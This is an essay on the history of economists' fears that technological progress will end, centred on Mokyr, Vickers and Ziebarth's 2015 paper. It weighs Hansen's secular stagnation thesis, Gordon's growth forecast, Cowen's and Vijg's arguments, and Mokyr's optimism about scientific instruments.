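# Chris Vickers, Joel Mokyr and Nicolas Ziebarth on the fear that technological progress will end

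## The 2015 paper and earlier fears that progress would end

Technological stagnation is the idea that the major inventions lie in the past and that economic growth will fade as their effects run out. Economists have worried about limits to growth since at least the late eighteenth century, though they have disagreed about what would cause them. In *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth*, Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) discussed this idea alongside two more familiar fears about machines and asked whether current worries differed from earlier ones.

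Joel Mokyr is an economic historian at Northwestern University. Chris Vickers, then at Auburn University, and Nicolas Ziebarth, then at the University of Iowa, took their doctorates at Northwestern. Their paper, in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reviews what economists wrote about technology from the late eighteenth century to the Great Depression and compares the fears of that period with current ones.

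Vickers, Mokyr and Ziebarth identify three anxieties about technology. The first is that machines will replace workers, causing unemployment and wider inequality at least for a time. The second concerns technology's moral effects. Nineteenth-century critics thought factory routine degraded the people who did it, and later critics fear a world with no work to do at all. Both anxieties assume that technology will keep advancing, perhaps faster than before, whereas the third is that it will stop advancing. In a short summary for the LSE Business Review, they call this "something of the reverse view" and cite Tyler Cowen and Robert Gordon as recent proponents. In the paper itself, they also cite Jan Vijg.

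The paper associates Lawrence Summers, the Harvard economist and former US Treasury secretary, with both of these opposing fears, citing his "neo-Luddite" lecture about technology and jobs and his revival of the word "stagnation". Mokyr and colleagues also note that worries about technology have often surfaced when growth was already weak. That is a reason to be somewhat wary of all these worries, since people living through a slump can mistake it for a trend.

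### Three terms

Labor productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because workers have more equipment, or because they and their employers have found better ways of doing things. Total factor productivity (TFP) is an attempt to isolate the better ways. It is the part of output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labor and capital:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labor's share of income × labor growth)

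If output and capital both grow by 3 percent a year, hours grow by 1 percent, and capital earns a third of income, labor productivity rises by about 2 percent a year. Subtracting the contributions of capital (1 point) and hours (0.67 points) from output growth leaves TFP growth of about 1.3 percent. The other 0.7 points of the productivity gain come from extra capital per hour. Economists often use TFP as a rough measure of innovation. But because it is a residual, it also includes any error in measuring the inputs, which matters in debates about the 1930s.

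The American economist Alvin Hansen coined the term "secular stagnation" for a lasting shortage of investment that keeps an economy below full employment ("secular" here means long-lasting). Later writers also use it for slow growth in general, which causes a good deal of confusion.

### A horizon for technology

People have to believe in progress before they can fear its end. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth follow the historian Robert Nisbet in tracing that belief to antiquity, where it appears in the Prometheus story and in Lucretius. It became a central idea about how societies change during the Enlightenment. Enlightenment writers held that progress was possible and desirable and that they knew how to bring it about, and they included material progress, roughly what economists now call growth. Mokyr and his colleagues call this a "faith". They then turn to people who doubted it because they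 thought not much remained to be done.

Their plainest example is the physicist Albert Michelson, who wrote in 1903 that science had already found the more important laws and facts of physics, and that new discoveries were very unlikely ever to supplant them. He repeated a quip, sometimes credited to Lord Kelvin, that future discoveries would lie "in the sixth place of decimals". Einstein published special relativity two years later. The story is a good argument against declaring a science finished, but it is only one man's remark, and engineers would still have plenty to build even if physics were complete.

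John Stuart Mill's "stationary state" had a different origin. Many classical economists expected that capital and population would one day stop growing. In *Economic impossibilities for our grandchildren?*, a lecture on the history of the stagnation idea, the economic historian Kevin O'Rourke (2016) explains David Ricardo's reasons. As capital and the number of workers grow while the supply of land stays fixed, food becomes more expensive, money wages rise to pay for it, and profits fall until nobody has a motive to save and invest. Ricardo hoped free trade would delay this. Mill, writing in 1848, rather liked the prospect. He thought that in the most advanced countries, better distribution now mattered more than increased production.

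Mokyr and colleagues say that Mill and some other nineteenth-century economists "came close to Lord Kelvin's view". That seems too strong for Mill, who wrote in the passage they quote that a stationary condition of capital and population "implies no stationary state of human improvement". He expected accumulation to end but the industrial arts to keep advancing, with people taking the gains as shorter hours instead of greater wealth.

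John Maynard Keynes held a related view in "Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren", which began as lectures in 1928 and which he revised in 1930 to account for the Depression. He was unusually optimistic for the time. He wrote that Britain was suffering from "growing-pains" because efficiency was improving faster than the labor market could absorb displaced workers. He expected science and compound interest to solve the economic problem within a century or so, leaving humanity with the harder problem of how to fill its time. He thought most people would still want a little work to feel content, and that fifteen hours a week would be enough.

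Keynes's figure was not far off the trend he could see, though it sounds fanciful now. Mokyr and colleagues report that the average week in US manufacturing fell from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and that at the same rate of decline it would have reached 25.4 hours by 2015. This projection subtracts about 0.3 hours every year. If the week had instead kept shrinking by a constant percentage, it would have been about 32 hours. Hours kept falling for a long time, though not to anything like Keynes's figure. In the highly industrialized western economies, annual hours per employee roughly halved between 1870 and 1998, from about 2,950 to 1,500.

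Vickers, Mokyr and Ziebarth end their history with a paragraph that contains three ideas. These need to be considered separately because different evidence is relevant to each.

Mill and Keynes believed in satiation, the idea that people would eventually have enough and further growth would lose its point. On this view, technology will certainly become good enough, and it doesn't matter whether anything remains to be discovered after that. One could test this by looking at what people want, for instance whether they turn down extra income in favor of free time.

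Recent pessimists often appeal to the idea of "low-hanging fruit", which holds that inventors made the easy and valuable inventions early, so each new gain takes more effort than the last. On this view, people still want more progress and there is still more to discover. The idea can be tested by measuring how much progress a given amount of research produces.

Another idea is that human knowledge has limits, so that past some point no amount of effort would help. Michelson's remark comes closest to this, but he thought physicists had already found the fundamental laws, not that the remaining ones were out of reach.

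Mokyr and colleagues suggest that pessimists who think the low-hanging fruit of invention is gone come close to the old stationary-state theorists. Both groups expect slower growth, but Mill would have welcomed it, while the pessimists expect people to keep wanting growth and not get it.

### Hansen's argument

Alvin Hansen, the most famous stagnationist, fits none of these positions well. He was a Harvard economist from the South Dakota frontier, and he gave the fullest early statement of his thesis in December 1938, as president of the American Economic Association. The collapse of the American recovery the year before helps explain his gloom. Backhouse and Boianovsky (2016), in *Secular stagnation*, describe that downturn as even more severe than the one in 1929.

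Hansen (1939) argues in *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth* that when everyone is at work, an economy produces more than its households consume. In a private economy, investment has to fill the gap, and if there is too little of it, output and employment fall. Hansen did not think low interest rates alone would cure a shortfall, because they affect firms' investment decisions much less than the profits firms expect from new projects.

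Hansen said profitable projects came from three sources: inventions, new territory and resources, and population growth. Before the First World War, output had grown by about 3 percent a year in western Europe and nearly 4 percent in the United States. Output per head had grown by about 1.5 percent a year in both, and population growth accounted for the rest. Since the capital stock had grown roughly in line with output, Hansen attributed about 40 percent of western Europe's capital formation in the later nineteenth century to population growth, and about 60 percent of America's. He thought population growth and new territory together accounted for "possibly somewhere near one-half" of all the century's capital formation. He called these rough estimates.

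Both sources were shrinking. The US population had grown by 16 million in the 1920s but was growing by only half that in the 1930s, and forecasters expected growth to slow further in the 1940s. The frontier had closed, and Hansen saw little prospect that investment abroad would regain its nineteenth-century importance. That left only technology, and Hansen concluded that private investment could sustain full employment only if technology advanced faster than it had in the past.

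Hansen also worried because new industries arrive in leaps. An industry such as railroads or automobiles draws enormous investment while it is expanding, and much less once it has reached its full size. American companies laid new railroad track at about the same rate through the 1870s, 1880s and 1890s, but Hansen thought even that was not enough, because steady building at a high level adds no new stimulus. "It is the cessation of growth which is disastrous," he said. Once growth stops, the economy has to wait for something equally large, and he thought nothing like that had appeared in the 1930s.

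Keynes had put the core of this into a formula the year before Hansen spoke, in a lecture to the Eugenics Society that Hansen read closely. In O’Rourke's notation, with *n* for population growth, *g* for growth in output per head and *K/Q* for the ratio of capital to yearly output:

net investment as a share of output = (*n* + *g*) × *K/Q*

Keynes took *K/Q* to be about 4 and saving to be between 8 and 15 percent of national income, so *n* + *g* had to be between 2 and 4 percent a year. If *g* is Hansen's 1.5 percent and *n* falls to zero, investment absorbs 6 percent of output. That is less than the bottom of Keynes's range for saving, and the difference results in unemployment.

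Public spending could make up some of the shortfall, and Hansen recommended tax relief for consumers and public investment in people, natural resources and shared facilities. But he was more cautious about spending than his reputation suggests. He put full-employment national income at about $80 billion. He wanted the government to spend heavily to stop income falling below $60 or $65 billion, then gradually reduce that spending as income neared $70 billion. Beyond that, he feared that wages and prices would spiral upward and that democratic governments would be unable to hold them down.

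### Did Hansen think innovation was exhausted?

Mokyr and colleagues write that Hansen feared "that economic growth was over, with population growth and technological innovation exhausted". They cite his 1938 book, *Full Recovery or Stagnation?*, for this, and cite the address for the same thesis a page later. Their summary is fair about population but not about innovation, at least as a reading of the address.

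Hansen saw "certainly no basis" for supposing that the age of new industries had ended, but he thought it equally baseless to assume that industries needing as much capital as the railroad would keep appearing on time. He complained that the 1930s had produced no innovations "of a magnitude sufficient to absorb large capital outlays". His concern was how much investment new technology required. An invention that lets a firm produce more with less equipment is progress, but it makes Hansen's problem worse. He also didn't think growth had to be over. He said that enough investment to employ everyone would raise output per head faster than ever before.

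He was also scornful of people who blamed machines for unemployment and wanted a pause in invention. He thought the country needed "an acceleration" instead. His colleague Alan Sweezy made the same correction in 1943. According to Backhouse and Boianovsky, Sweezy said that stagnation meant idle capacity and idle workers, not an end to technical progress, and that technology had advanced rapidly in the 1930s. Sweezy later called the term itself misleading.

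O'Rourke distinguishes secular stagnation from a slowdown in technology even more sharply. In his usage, secular stagnation is a problem of aggregate demand. People want to save more than firms want to invest, and unemployment persists unless the government acts. A slowdown in technology is a problem of supply, which is how much the economy could produce with everyone at work. Either problem can occur without the other, but each can make the other worse. Slower invention gives firms less to invest in, and long unemployment can damage an economy's capacity to grow. More public spending is an answer to weak demand, but not obviously to a slowdown in technology.

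Summers revived the term at an International Monetary Fund conference in November 2013 to describe a problem of demand. He was puzzled that the huge credit boom before the 2008 crisis had not overheated the economy, and that growth stayed weak after the crisis had passed. He suggested that the interest rate needed to balance saving and investment at full employment might have fallen below zero, and central banks could not easily cut rates that far. Gordon then used the same term for a "supply side" version about slowing potential growth, so by 2015 economists were using one phrase for two different problems. Marginal Revolution's *George Terborgh’s The Bogey of Economic Maturity* (2014), a blog post on a 1945 attack on Hansen, notes that writers of that time also mixed the two freely, and leaves open whether they were confused or had a point.

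The distinction weakens one part of the 2015 paper's case, that people have announced the end of progress before and been wrong. Hansen is the best-known economist among its examples, but he made a different prediction.

### What happened next

His own prediction seemed to fail too. Many economists expected a slump when military spending stopped in 1945, but the western economies grew rapidly until the 1970s. O'Rourke attributes the error in the American case to the baby boom. Population growth had seemed likely to keep falling, but it more than doubled after the war. In Britain population mattered less, and the main change was much faster technological progress.

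Hansen held to his view, arguing in the 1950s that the boom had needed a vastly larger role for government and that private investment alone would not have produced it. That is hard to refute, since we can't observe the postwar decades with a small government. George Terborgh, who wrote the 1945 attack, had a better objection. According to Backhouse and Boianovsky, he pointed out that the frontier had closed and population growth had slowed by the end of the nineteenth century without causing a depression. Backhouse and Boianovsky think events did less to discredit the idea than people suppose. Businessmen disliked it, and by the 1970s most macroeconomists were using models in which a permanent shortage of demand made little sense.

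The 1930s turned out to offer little support for the idea that technology was exhausted. Field (2003), in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, proposed that the years 1929 to 1941 were the most technologically progressive of any comparable period in American history. Much of the argument depends on the choice of end date. The standard figures, from the economist John Kendrick, stopped at 1937 and showed TFP growing by 1.6 percent a year from 1929, slower than the 2 percent of the 1920s. But unemployment was still 14.3 percent in 1937, against 3.2 percent in 1929, and measured productivity is usually lower when an economy is running below capacity. By 1941 unemployment was down to 9.9 percent. The war could hardly explain the gains by then, because only 2.5 percent of 1941–45 military spending had taken place.

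Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, restates the finding and puts growth in both labor productivity and TFP at almost 3 percent a year in the private nonfarm economy. He credits the completed switch to electric power in factories, the construction of roads, bridges and dams, and a surge in industrial research, where employment rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 27,777 in 1940. He thinks these gains laid the foundations for postwar growth, and that the war set manufacturing productivity back.

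The 1930s may not hold the century's record for TFP growth. In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) rebuilt the figures for 38 industries and made a fuller allowance for schooling. High schools enrolled 11 percent of Americans aged 14 to 17 in 1900 and 68 percent in 1938, and Kendrick's method missed much of the resulting improvement in the quality of labor. Attributing more of the growth in output to better-educated workers leaves less for TFP. They estimate that TFP grew 1.86 percent a year in 1929–41, compared with 1.98 percent in 1948–60 and 2.21 percent in 1960–73. In the version published in the *Economic Journal*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2019) called it "unlikely" that the 1930s held the record.

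Even the lower figure is well above their average of 1.3 percent for 1899–1941, so nobody in this dispute thinks that innovation had stopped. The implications for Hansen are less clear. On O'Rourke's numbers, American technology was advancing fast enough that investment should have held up, which suggests that the Depression there had other causes and that the Hansen–Keynes explanation fits interwar Britain better. Yet Field also finds that private capital and labor inputs hardly grew between 1929 and 1941. Output rose because firms got more from what they already had, which is close to Hansen's complaint that there was plenty of invention but not much of it required new capital.

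## The case for stagnation in the 2010s

Hansen worried that new inventions would not need enough capital, while the pessimists of the early 2010s thought that invention had weakened and was adding less to output than before.

Robert Gordon, a macroeconomist and Mokyr's colleague at Northwestern, made the most detailed case in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) and revised it in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014). He started from the idea that growth is historically unusual. In Britain, output per person grew by roughly 0.2 percent a year between 1300 and 1700. Growth in the leading economy, first Britain and then the United States, sped up after 1750, peaked in the middle of the twentieth century and then slowed. Gordon thought the growth of the last 250 years might turn out to be a single episode, whereas economists since the 1950s had assumed that growth would continue forever.

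### Inventions that could happen only once

Gordon divides those 250 years into three industrial revolutions. The first brought steam, cotton spinning and railroads, and the third brought computers and the internet. He thinks the second, whose main inventions came between 1870 and 1900, mattered most. In three months of 1879, Thomas Edison made a working light bulb, Karl Benz made a reliable combustion engine, and David Hughes sent a wireless signal across several hundred meters of London. Gordon calls these general purpose technologies, which the whole economy uses and which lead to many further inventions.

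The Romans had running water, but American cities brought it into ordinary homes between 1890 and 1930. According to an 1886 survey Gordon cites, the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. A tap in the house eliminated this work, so no later invention can save that labor again.

Many of the gains had an upper or lower limit. As Gordon put it, "something cannot be more than 100 percent of itself". By 1930 nearly all urban homes had electricity, gas, a telephone, water and sewer connections, and by 1970 nearly all households had the main electric appliances. The population went from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban. Other measures fell toward zero. Infant mortality dropped from about 20 percent to almost nothing in the first half of the twentieth century, and heating and air conditioning removed most of the difference between summer and winter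 temperatures indoors.

Gordon's favorite example, travel speed, has a different kind of limit. Passengers once traveled at the pace of a horse. By 1958 the Boeing 707 carried them at 550 miles an hour, and airliners now fly a little slower to save fuel. No arithmetic limit prevents a faster airliner, but the extra speed would have to be worth the fuel.

The second industrial revolution took about a century to have its full effect. Television, air conditioning, interstate highways and jet travel all extended it, and Gordon thinks Americans had finished most of this work by the early 1970s. Later improvements were smaller, such as replacing window air conditioners with central ones.

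Freethink's *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* replies that every invention happens only once. That is true, so Gordon must also claim that later inventions are worth less than earlier ones. He supports this claim with a thought experiment that offers two options. You can keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop connected to Amazon, but nothing invented since. Or you can have everything up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but must carry your own water and use an outhouse. His audiences found the choice so easy that they laughed.

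Asking people to give up either running water or recent electronics is a good argument against being too impressed by the iPad. But the choice is between one of the great inventions of the nineteenth century and a single decade of electronics, and people get to keep the computers and internet they already had. Choosing between running water and all digital technology would be harder, though I suspect most people would still choose running water.

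### The productivity record

Gordon's main evidence is output per hour across the whole American economy, which grew by 2.36 percent a year from 1891 to 1972 and by 1.59 percent a year from 1972 to 2013. Within the second period, growth was 1.38 percent a year until 1996, rose to 2.54 percent between 1996 and 2004, and then fell to 1.33 percent.

Gordon credits the productivity revival to e-mail, the web and online commerce, and thinks it ended because firms needed to reorganize around them only once. By about 2005, offices had the flat screens and connected computers they still had a decade later. Computers had been replacing clerical work since the 1960s, so the slow productivity growth before 1996 is puzzling. One explanation Gordon cites is that computers were then too small a part of the capital stock to have much effect. He adds that the slowdown would have been worse without computers.

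Prices also suggest that the late 1990s were exceptional. The performance-adjusted price of computing and communications equipment was falling by 15 percent a year in 1998 but by barely 1 percent a year in 2012. Gordon also points out that the industries making this equipment shrank from 8.5 percent of American manufacturing in 2000 to 3 percent in 2013. That is weaker evidence, because much of the production had moved to Asia and American firms could still buy the equipment.

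Gordon wrote soon after a severe slump and tried to allow for it. In his 2012 paper, he looks ahead from 2007 as if the financial crisis had never happened. The slowdown he describes began in 2004, before the recession. He also argues that productivity growth has had no regular relationship to the business cycle since the mid-1980s.

Although Gordon's claim is about innovation, he uses labor productivity here rather than TFP because he thinks investment in new equipment is mostly a result of innovation. Without new technology, as the economist Evsey Domar put it, firms would pile wooden plows on top of wooden plows. That leaves innovation and education as the sources of productivity growth. But high-school completion stopped rising around 1970, so some of the slowdown that Gordon attributes to innovation may have come from education.

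### The forecast as a sum

The 2014 forecast covers the 25 to 40 years after 2007. It starts from the 2.0 percent a year by which output per person grew between 1891 and 2007, and relies on a simple identity:

output per person = output per hour × hours worked per person

The growth rate of output per person is the sum of the growth rates of productivity (output per hour) and hours per person. Between 1972 and 1996, women's move into paid work raised hours per person by 0.57 percent a year. Output per person therefore grew by 1.95 percent a year, almost as fast as before, even though productivity growth had slowed sharply.

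Demographic change now slows growth. Hours per person fell by about 0.1 percent a year over the long period, and Gordon expects them to fall by 0.4 percent a year as the baby boomers retire and other adults leave the labor force. He subtracts the difference of 0.3 percentage points, which leaves annual growth of 1.7 percent.

Gordon subtracts 0.2 percentage points for education. Rising attainment added about 0.35 points a year to growth between 1890 and 1970, and the economist Dale Jorgenson estimated that this contribution would shrink by 0.27 points. Gordon rounds that down to 0.2, leaving growth at 1.5 percent.

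The innovation slowdown subtracts another 0.6 percentage points, the difference between average productivity growth of 2.2 percent in 1891–2007 and 1.6 percent since 1972. That leaves output per person growing by 0.9 percent a year. Gordon's separate productivity forecast gives the same result, because output per hour grows by 1.3 percent a year while hours per person fall by 0.4 percent.

Gordon's last two subtractions are for inequality and public debt. Between 1993 and 2012, the incomes of the bottom 99 percent grew about half a percentage point a year more slowly than the average. If that gap continues, their income would grow by 0.4 percent a year. Gordon subtracts another 0.2 points, a figure he admits is arbitrary, for the higher taxes or smaller benefits needed to control public debt. The disposable income of the bottom 99 percent would then grow by 0.2 percent a year.

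These small differences compound. Output per person was $49,387 in 2007, in 2009 dollars. With growth of 2.0 percent a year, it would reach about $200,000 by 2077, and with 0.9 percent, about $93,000. An income growing at 0.2 percent a year would rise by only 15 percent over those 70 years. Gordon (2012) wrote in the Wall Street Journal essay *Why Innovation Won't Save Us* that living standards had doubled every 35 years and that for most people the next doubling might take a century or more.

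Gordon's 0.2 percent is therefore a forecast of income growth for the bottom 99 percent, not of technological progress or average growth. He attributes about two-thirds of the fall from 2.0 to 0.2 percent to "headwinds", his name for the forces other than innovation that hold incomes back. But innovation accounts for more than half of the fall in the growth of average output per person, 0.6 of 1.1 percentage points. His deduction for rising inequality is also less secure than it looks, because it extends the trend of the last few decades. The top 1 percent had about the same share of income in 2007 as in 1913, so the incomes of the other 99 percent kept pace with the average over that whole period.

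He assumed that innovation would continue at its average pace since 1972, including the good years of 1996–2004, and would not slow further. He thought even this might be too optimistic, since the next 40 years would have to produce innovations as important as the personal computer, the internet, bar codes and the mobile phone. In 2014 he looked at medicine, small robots, 3-D printing, big data and driverless vehicles and expected less from them than the optimists did, but he did not factor those doubts into his forecast.

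Gordon, unlike Michelson, calls the prediction that innovation will end a "trap". He lists people who fell into it, including the Western Union managers who dismissed the telephone in 1876, and he does not claim that everything useful has been invented.

### What changed after 2012

The 2012 paper reached the same final figure by a different route. The numbers below are percentage points of annual growth.

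| | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting rate | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Demography | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Education | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Innovation slowdown | none | −0.6 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Globalization | −0.2 | no figure |
| Energy and environment | −0.2 | no figure |
| Debt | −0.3 | −0.2 |
| Result for the bottom 99 percent | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The earlier calculation started from growth in 1987–2007, so it didn't need to subtract separately for a slowdown that had begun in 1972. It also ended with consumption instead of disposable income. By 2014 Gordon had stopped putting numbers on two of the six headwinds, because globalization was hard to separate from inequality and William Nordhaus's estimates implied that even three degrees of warming over 70 years would reduce annual growth by only about 0.04 percentage points.

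Two different calculations both come to 0.2 percent, which is suspicious. Gordon wrote openly in 2012 that he had chosen the number for "shock value" because it matched British growth before 1700, and that any figure below 1 percent would make his point. The forecast's direction deserves more weight than the exact figure.

Gordon's sequel also puts the headwinds first, because he felt that his 2012 subtitle, "Faltering Innovation Confronts the Six Headwinds", had led readers to argue about innovation and ignore the rest. Mokyr and colleagues cite the 2012 version and include slow productivity growth among the headwinds. In Gordon's scheme, slow productivity growth results partly from the headwinds, through education, and partly from weaker innovation.

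### Cowen's low-hanging fruit

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, made a broader argument in *The Great Stagnation*, a 15,000-word e-book. According to The Week, he dates the stagnation from 1974, close to Gordon's 1972. He attributes it to America having used up its "low-hanging fruit", which Reason's *Not So Stagnant* lists as free land, technological breakthroughs, and clever children who had not yet had much schooling.

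The schooling argument closely resembles Gordon's point about ceilings. Cowen's figures, as reported by Econlib (2011), show that 6.4 percent of Americans of high-school age graduated in 1900, 80 percent in the late 1960s, and about 74 percent more recently. College attendance rose from 0.25 percent to 40 percent. A country can move from little schooling to mass schooling only once. Econlib's reviewer challenged all three of Cowen's factors but found this one more persuasive.

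Land is the weakest of the three. Mother Jones objected that Europe had run out of land too. Terborgh's objection to Hansen also applies, since American productivity grew quickly for decades after the frontier closed.

For technology, Cowen relied on Jonathan Huebner's data, in which innovation per person peaked in 1873. He thought inventing had been easier then, when amateurs could do it. New Left Review objected that this measure divides by the world's population and gives a simple nineteenth-century invention the same weight as a sophisticated modern one. The measure is also weak evidence on whether ideas have become harder to find, because most of the world's people are not trying to invent anything.

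Gordon treats education as a headwind, separate from innovation, while Cowen counts it as one of the easy gains that ran out. Cowen explains the financial crisis by saying, "We thought we were richer than we were" (quoted in Seliger 2011, a review of his book that is also titled *The Great Stagnation*). Gordon deliberately left the crisis out of his argument.

Cowen is less precise about what he is predicting. A Cato Institute reviewer complains that he never defines stagnation, and finds his case reasonable only if the word means slower growth rather than no growth. Cowen's main proposals are to give scientists more respect and learn to live with stagnation. But in his subtitle he promises that America will "(eventually) feel better", while Gordon's forecast includes no such recovery.

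### Vijg on why societies stop innovating

The geneticist Jan Vijg put more of the blame on society. In *The American Technological Challenge*, Vijg (2011) argues that a society's technological fate depends only partly on invention, since people also have to adopt what inventors produce. He argues that slowdowns have happened repeatedly in history, when states were at peace and governments protected citizens from every possible harm, because people then stopped taking the risks that major new technology requires. He believes violent conflict between states has the opposite effect. He thinks the age of grand projects such as the interstate highways, the Moon landings and the early internet is over, and that small improvements have taken their place.

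Gordon draws on Vijg's work when he discusses medicine. Vijg documents rising costs and fewer major new drugs, and blames part of the problem on American drug-testing rules that discourage risk. The rising costs alone could fit either man's theory, since researchers may have already found the easier drugs, or regulators may have made all drugs more expensive to develop.

AEI's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* (2024) distinguishes theories that attribute stagnation to avoidable choices, such as putting safety ahead of innovation, from theories that attribute it to physical limits. Vijg's theory is in the first group, and if he is right, a country could speed up innovation by accepting more risk. Gordon's argument about one-time inventions is closer to the second, because once every home in a city has running water, no change in the law would let the city repeat that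 improvement.

Vijg's claim about war is harder to accept. Edison and Benz made their breakthroughs in 1879, during the peace among the major western European powers that lasted from 1871 to 1914. Field thinks the Second World War set American manufacturing productivity back. Even if Vijg is wrong about war, he could be right about regulation. That claim would be easier to test, by comparing similar technologies under strict and loose rules.

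## The reply: unsolved problems, competition and better scientific tools

Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth answer the pessimists in a short section near the end of their paper, called "The Technological Horizon". They warn that specific predictions about technology are almost always imprudent, then say they doubt that a horizon will be reached "within a few decades". By a horizon they mean either a limit to technological progress or a point at which most consumers have all they want.

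This is a modest claim. Gordon assumed that innovation would continue at its average pace since 1972, not that it would end, so he could accept everything in this section and still expect incomes to grow slowly. The reply works better against Mill and Keynes, who expected that people would one day have enough.

Mokyr and colleagues first argue that the world will not soon run out of pressing technological problems, partly because earlier technology keeps creating them. Industrialization produced the greenhouse gases that make clean energy necessary, and bacteria have become resistant to penicillin and the sulfa drugs. Mokyr had gone further in a 2013 column for the economics site VoxEU, arguing that each solution upsets something else and so creates new demand. People who talk of low-hanging fruit assume instead that an invention settles a need and lets inventors move on. Nitrogen fertilizer,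 for instance, helped prevent famines but then polluted groundwater and fed algae blooms.

This is a good reason to think inventors will stay busy, but a weaker reason to expect living standards to rise, because an antibiotic that replaces one that has stopped working only restores what patients had before. Mokyr (2017), in *The Past and the Future of Innovation*, accepts that some future innovation may go toward "maintaining what we already have".

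The paper's next reason to expect continued progress is competition among firms, nations and trading blocs. Vickers, Mokyr and Ziebarth cite William Mildmay, who conceded in 1765 that machinery might "destroy the necessity of labour" but wanted Britain to adopt it anyway, because other nations would otherwise outcompete Britain. Rivalry does keep people trying, but rivals can also spend a great deal canceling out each other's efforts. Gordon thinks this is true of most corporate uses of "big data". For example, airlines search their frequent-flyer records to win passengers from other airlines, which do the same.

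If the remaining inventions are harder to make, need and competition won't make them easier. Better research tools, the paper's third reason, might. Scientists can now store and search enormous amounts of data, and findings that once took years or centuries to travel between Asia and Europe arrive in minutes. The only figures the authors give for these improvements are about DNA.

### The price of a genome

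According to the paper, the Human Genome Project spent $3 billion to sequence one human genome, and by 2013 sequencing one cost about $5,000. That would be a 600,000-fold fall. Vickers, Mokyr and Ziebarth single out the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), a method of copying DNA.

The two figures measure different things. According to the National Human Genome Research Institute, $3 billion was the amount the US was originally projected to contribute to the whole project. The US actually spent about $2.7 billion, which also paid for mapping, work on other species, new technology and bioethics. The institute puts the cost of the first human sequence at between $500 million and $1 billion, and estimates that a second would have cost about $50 million in 2003.

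The institute's own cost series, which Mokyr used in 2017, is a better guide. It puts the cost per genome at $95 million in 2001 and about $1,250 in 2015. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* reproduces the series, which runs to May 2022. By then the cost was below $1,000.

The paper's starting figure was therefore about 30 times too high, but the corrected fall is still much faster than Moore's Law, under which computing power doubles every two years. At that pace, a genome would still have cost about $740,000 in 2015. Some of the fall reflects a change in the product. Since 2008 the costs in the series have been for sequences that researchers assemble using an existing reference genome, so today's low cost depends on the money already spent on the first genome.

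It is doubtful that PCR deserves the main credit for the fall in sequencing costs. Biologists had used it since the 1980s, but NHGRI dates the steepest fall from January 2008, when its sequencing centers switched to "next-generation" machines that read many fragments of DNA at once. PCR did help, because many of those machines copy DNA in a similar way.

A bigger difficulty is that the price of a tool does not measure what researchers discover with it. Gordon wrote in 2014 that medical advances based on the genome had already proved disappointing, though it may have been too early to judge. Still, the example is evidence of a much better tool, and the paper does not connect it to faster growth.

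### Mokyr's loop

Mokyr makes the argument about tools more fully in his solo work, starting with why earlier bursts of invention died out. Before about 1750, he says, people could often make things work without knowing why. They had "iron-making without metallurgy, farming without soil science". They relied on luck, intuition and small improvements, and progress of that kind eventually ran into diminishing returns. Once people understood why a technique worked, they could refine it, combine it with others and adapt it to new uses.

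In his Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), Mokyr divides ideas into propositional knowledge (knowing what is true of the world) and prescriptive knowledge (knowing how to do things). Science is mostly the first kind and technology the second, and each improves the other.

Technology helps science by giving scientists working inventions to explain. Sadi Carnot pioneered thermodynamics in 1824 after watching a steam engine, and the Wright brothers' flight prompted the theory of aerodynamics. Technology also supplies instruments that detect things too small or too distant for human senses, and these matter more for Mokyr's argument. The historian of science Derek Price called what they show us "artificial revelation".

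The telescope is the most famous example, but Mokyr thinks the barometer did more for technology. Evangelista Torricelli invented it in 1643 and used it to show that the atmosphere has pressure. At about the same time, instrument makers perfected the vacuum pump. Mokyr writes in a 2014 column for VoxEU that these two advances helped to inspire the first steam engines, in which the atmosphere pushed a piston into a partial vacuum. The barometer had led to a scientific discovery, which then led to a new technology in a different field.

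Early microscope lenses blurred the image and distorted its colors until Joseph Jackson Lister greatly reduced both problems in the 1820s. Researchers could then see bacteria clearly, which helped lead to the germ theory of disease. X-ray crystallography, which dates from 1912, reveals a molecule's structure from the way its crystals scatter X-rays. Rosalind Franklin used it in the work that led to the discovery of DNA's structure, and Mokyr counts 29 other Nobel-winning projects that depended on it.

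Mokyr considers computers and lasers the most powerful new tools of recent decades. Researchers use computers to find patterns in data that no person could see and to approximate solutions to equations that nobody can solve exactly. They can also simulate a material with the properties they want before they make it, whereas William Perkin discovered a purple dye by chance in 1856. The laser's inventors supposedly thought it was a technique "in search of an application". Scientists now use lasers to analyze the chemistry of rocks and tissues, map terrain and detect gravitational waves.

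This is why Mokyr dislikes the fruit metaphor, or at least wants to extend it. Science builds taller ladders, so fruit that was once out of reach becomes easy to pick. In the Nobel lecture he adds that the best fruit may be near the top and that the tree is still growing.

He accepts that other sources of growth, such as capital, wider trade and better institutions, add less and less as a country gets more of them. His optimism depends on useful knowledge not having the same diminishing returns.

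A loop can continue indefinitely while the total gain from it levels off, though. If each round of new instruments leads to advances worth 80 percent of the previous round's, the total will never exceed five times the value of the first round, however many rounds follow. If each round is worth at least as much as the one before, the total has no limit. Mokyr's examples show that the loop exists, but not which of these cases it resembles.

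Mokyr has become more careful about whether technological progress will continue. In 2014 he wrote that the process "seems unbounded". In 2017 he wrote that the question of diminishing returns "is and will probably remain unresolved". He said that theory is of little help and that he had so far found the evidence for diminishing returns unpersuasive. His 2017 position seems right to me, but it is much weaker than the promise in his 2013 column that "the best is still to come".

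### Gordon's answer

Gordon replied to the 2013 column in 2014. He wrote that Mokyr "assumes that an instrument is necessary for an outcome" and gave Lister's microscope and Pasteur's germ theory as the example. He did not explain what was wrong with this assumption, which is hard to dispute in the case of germ theory.

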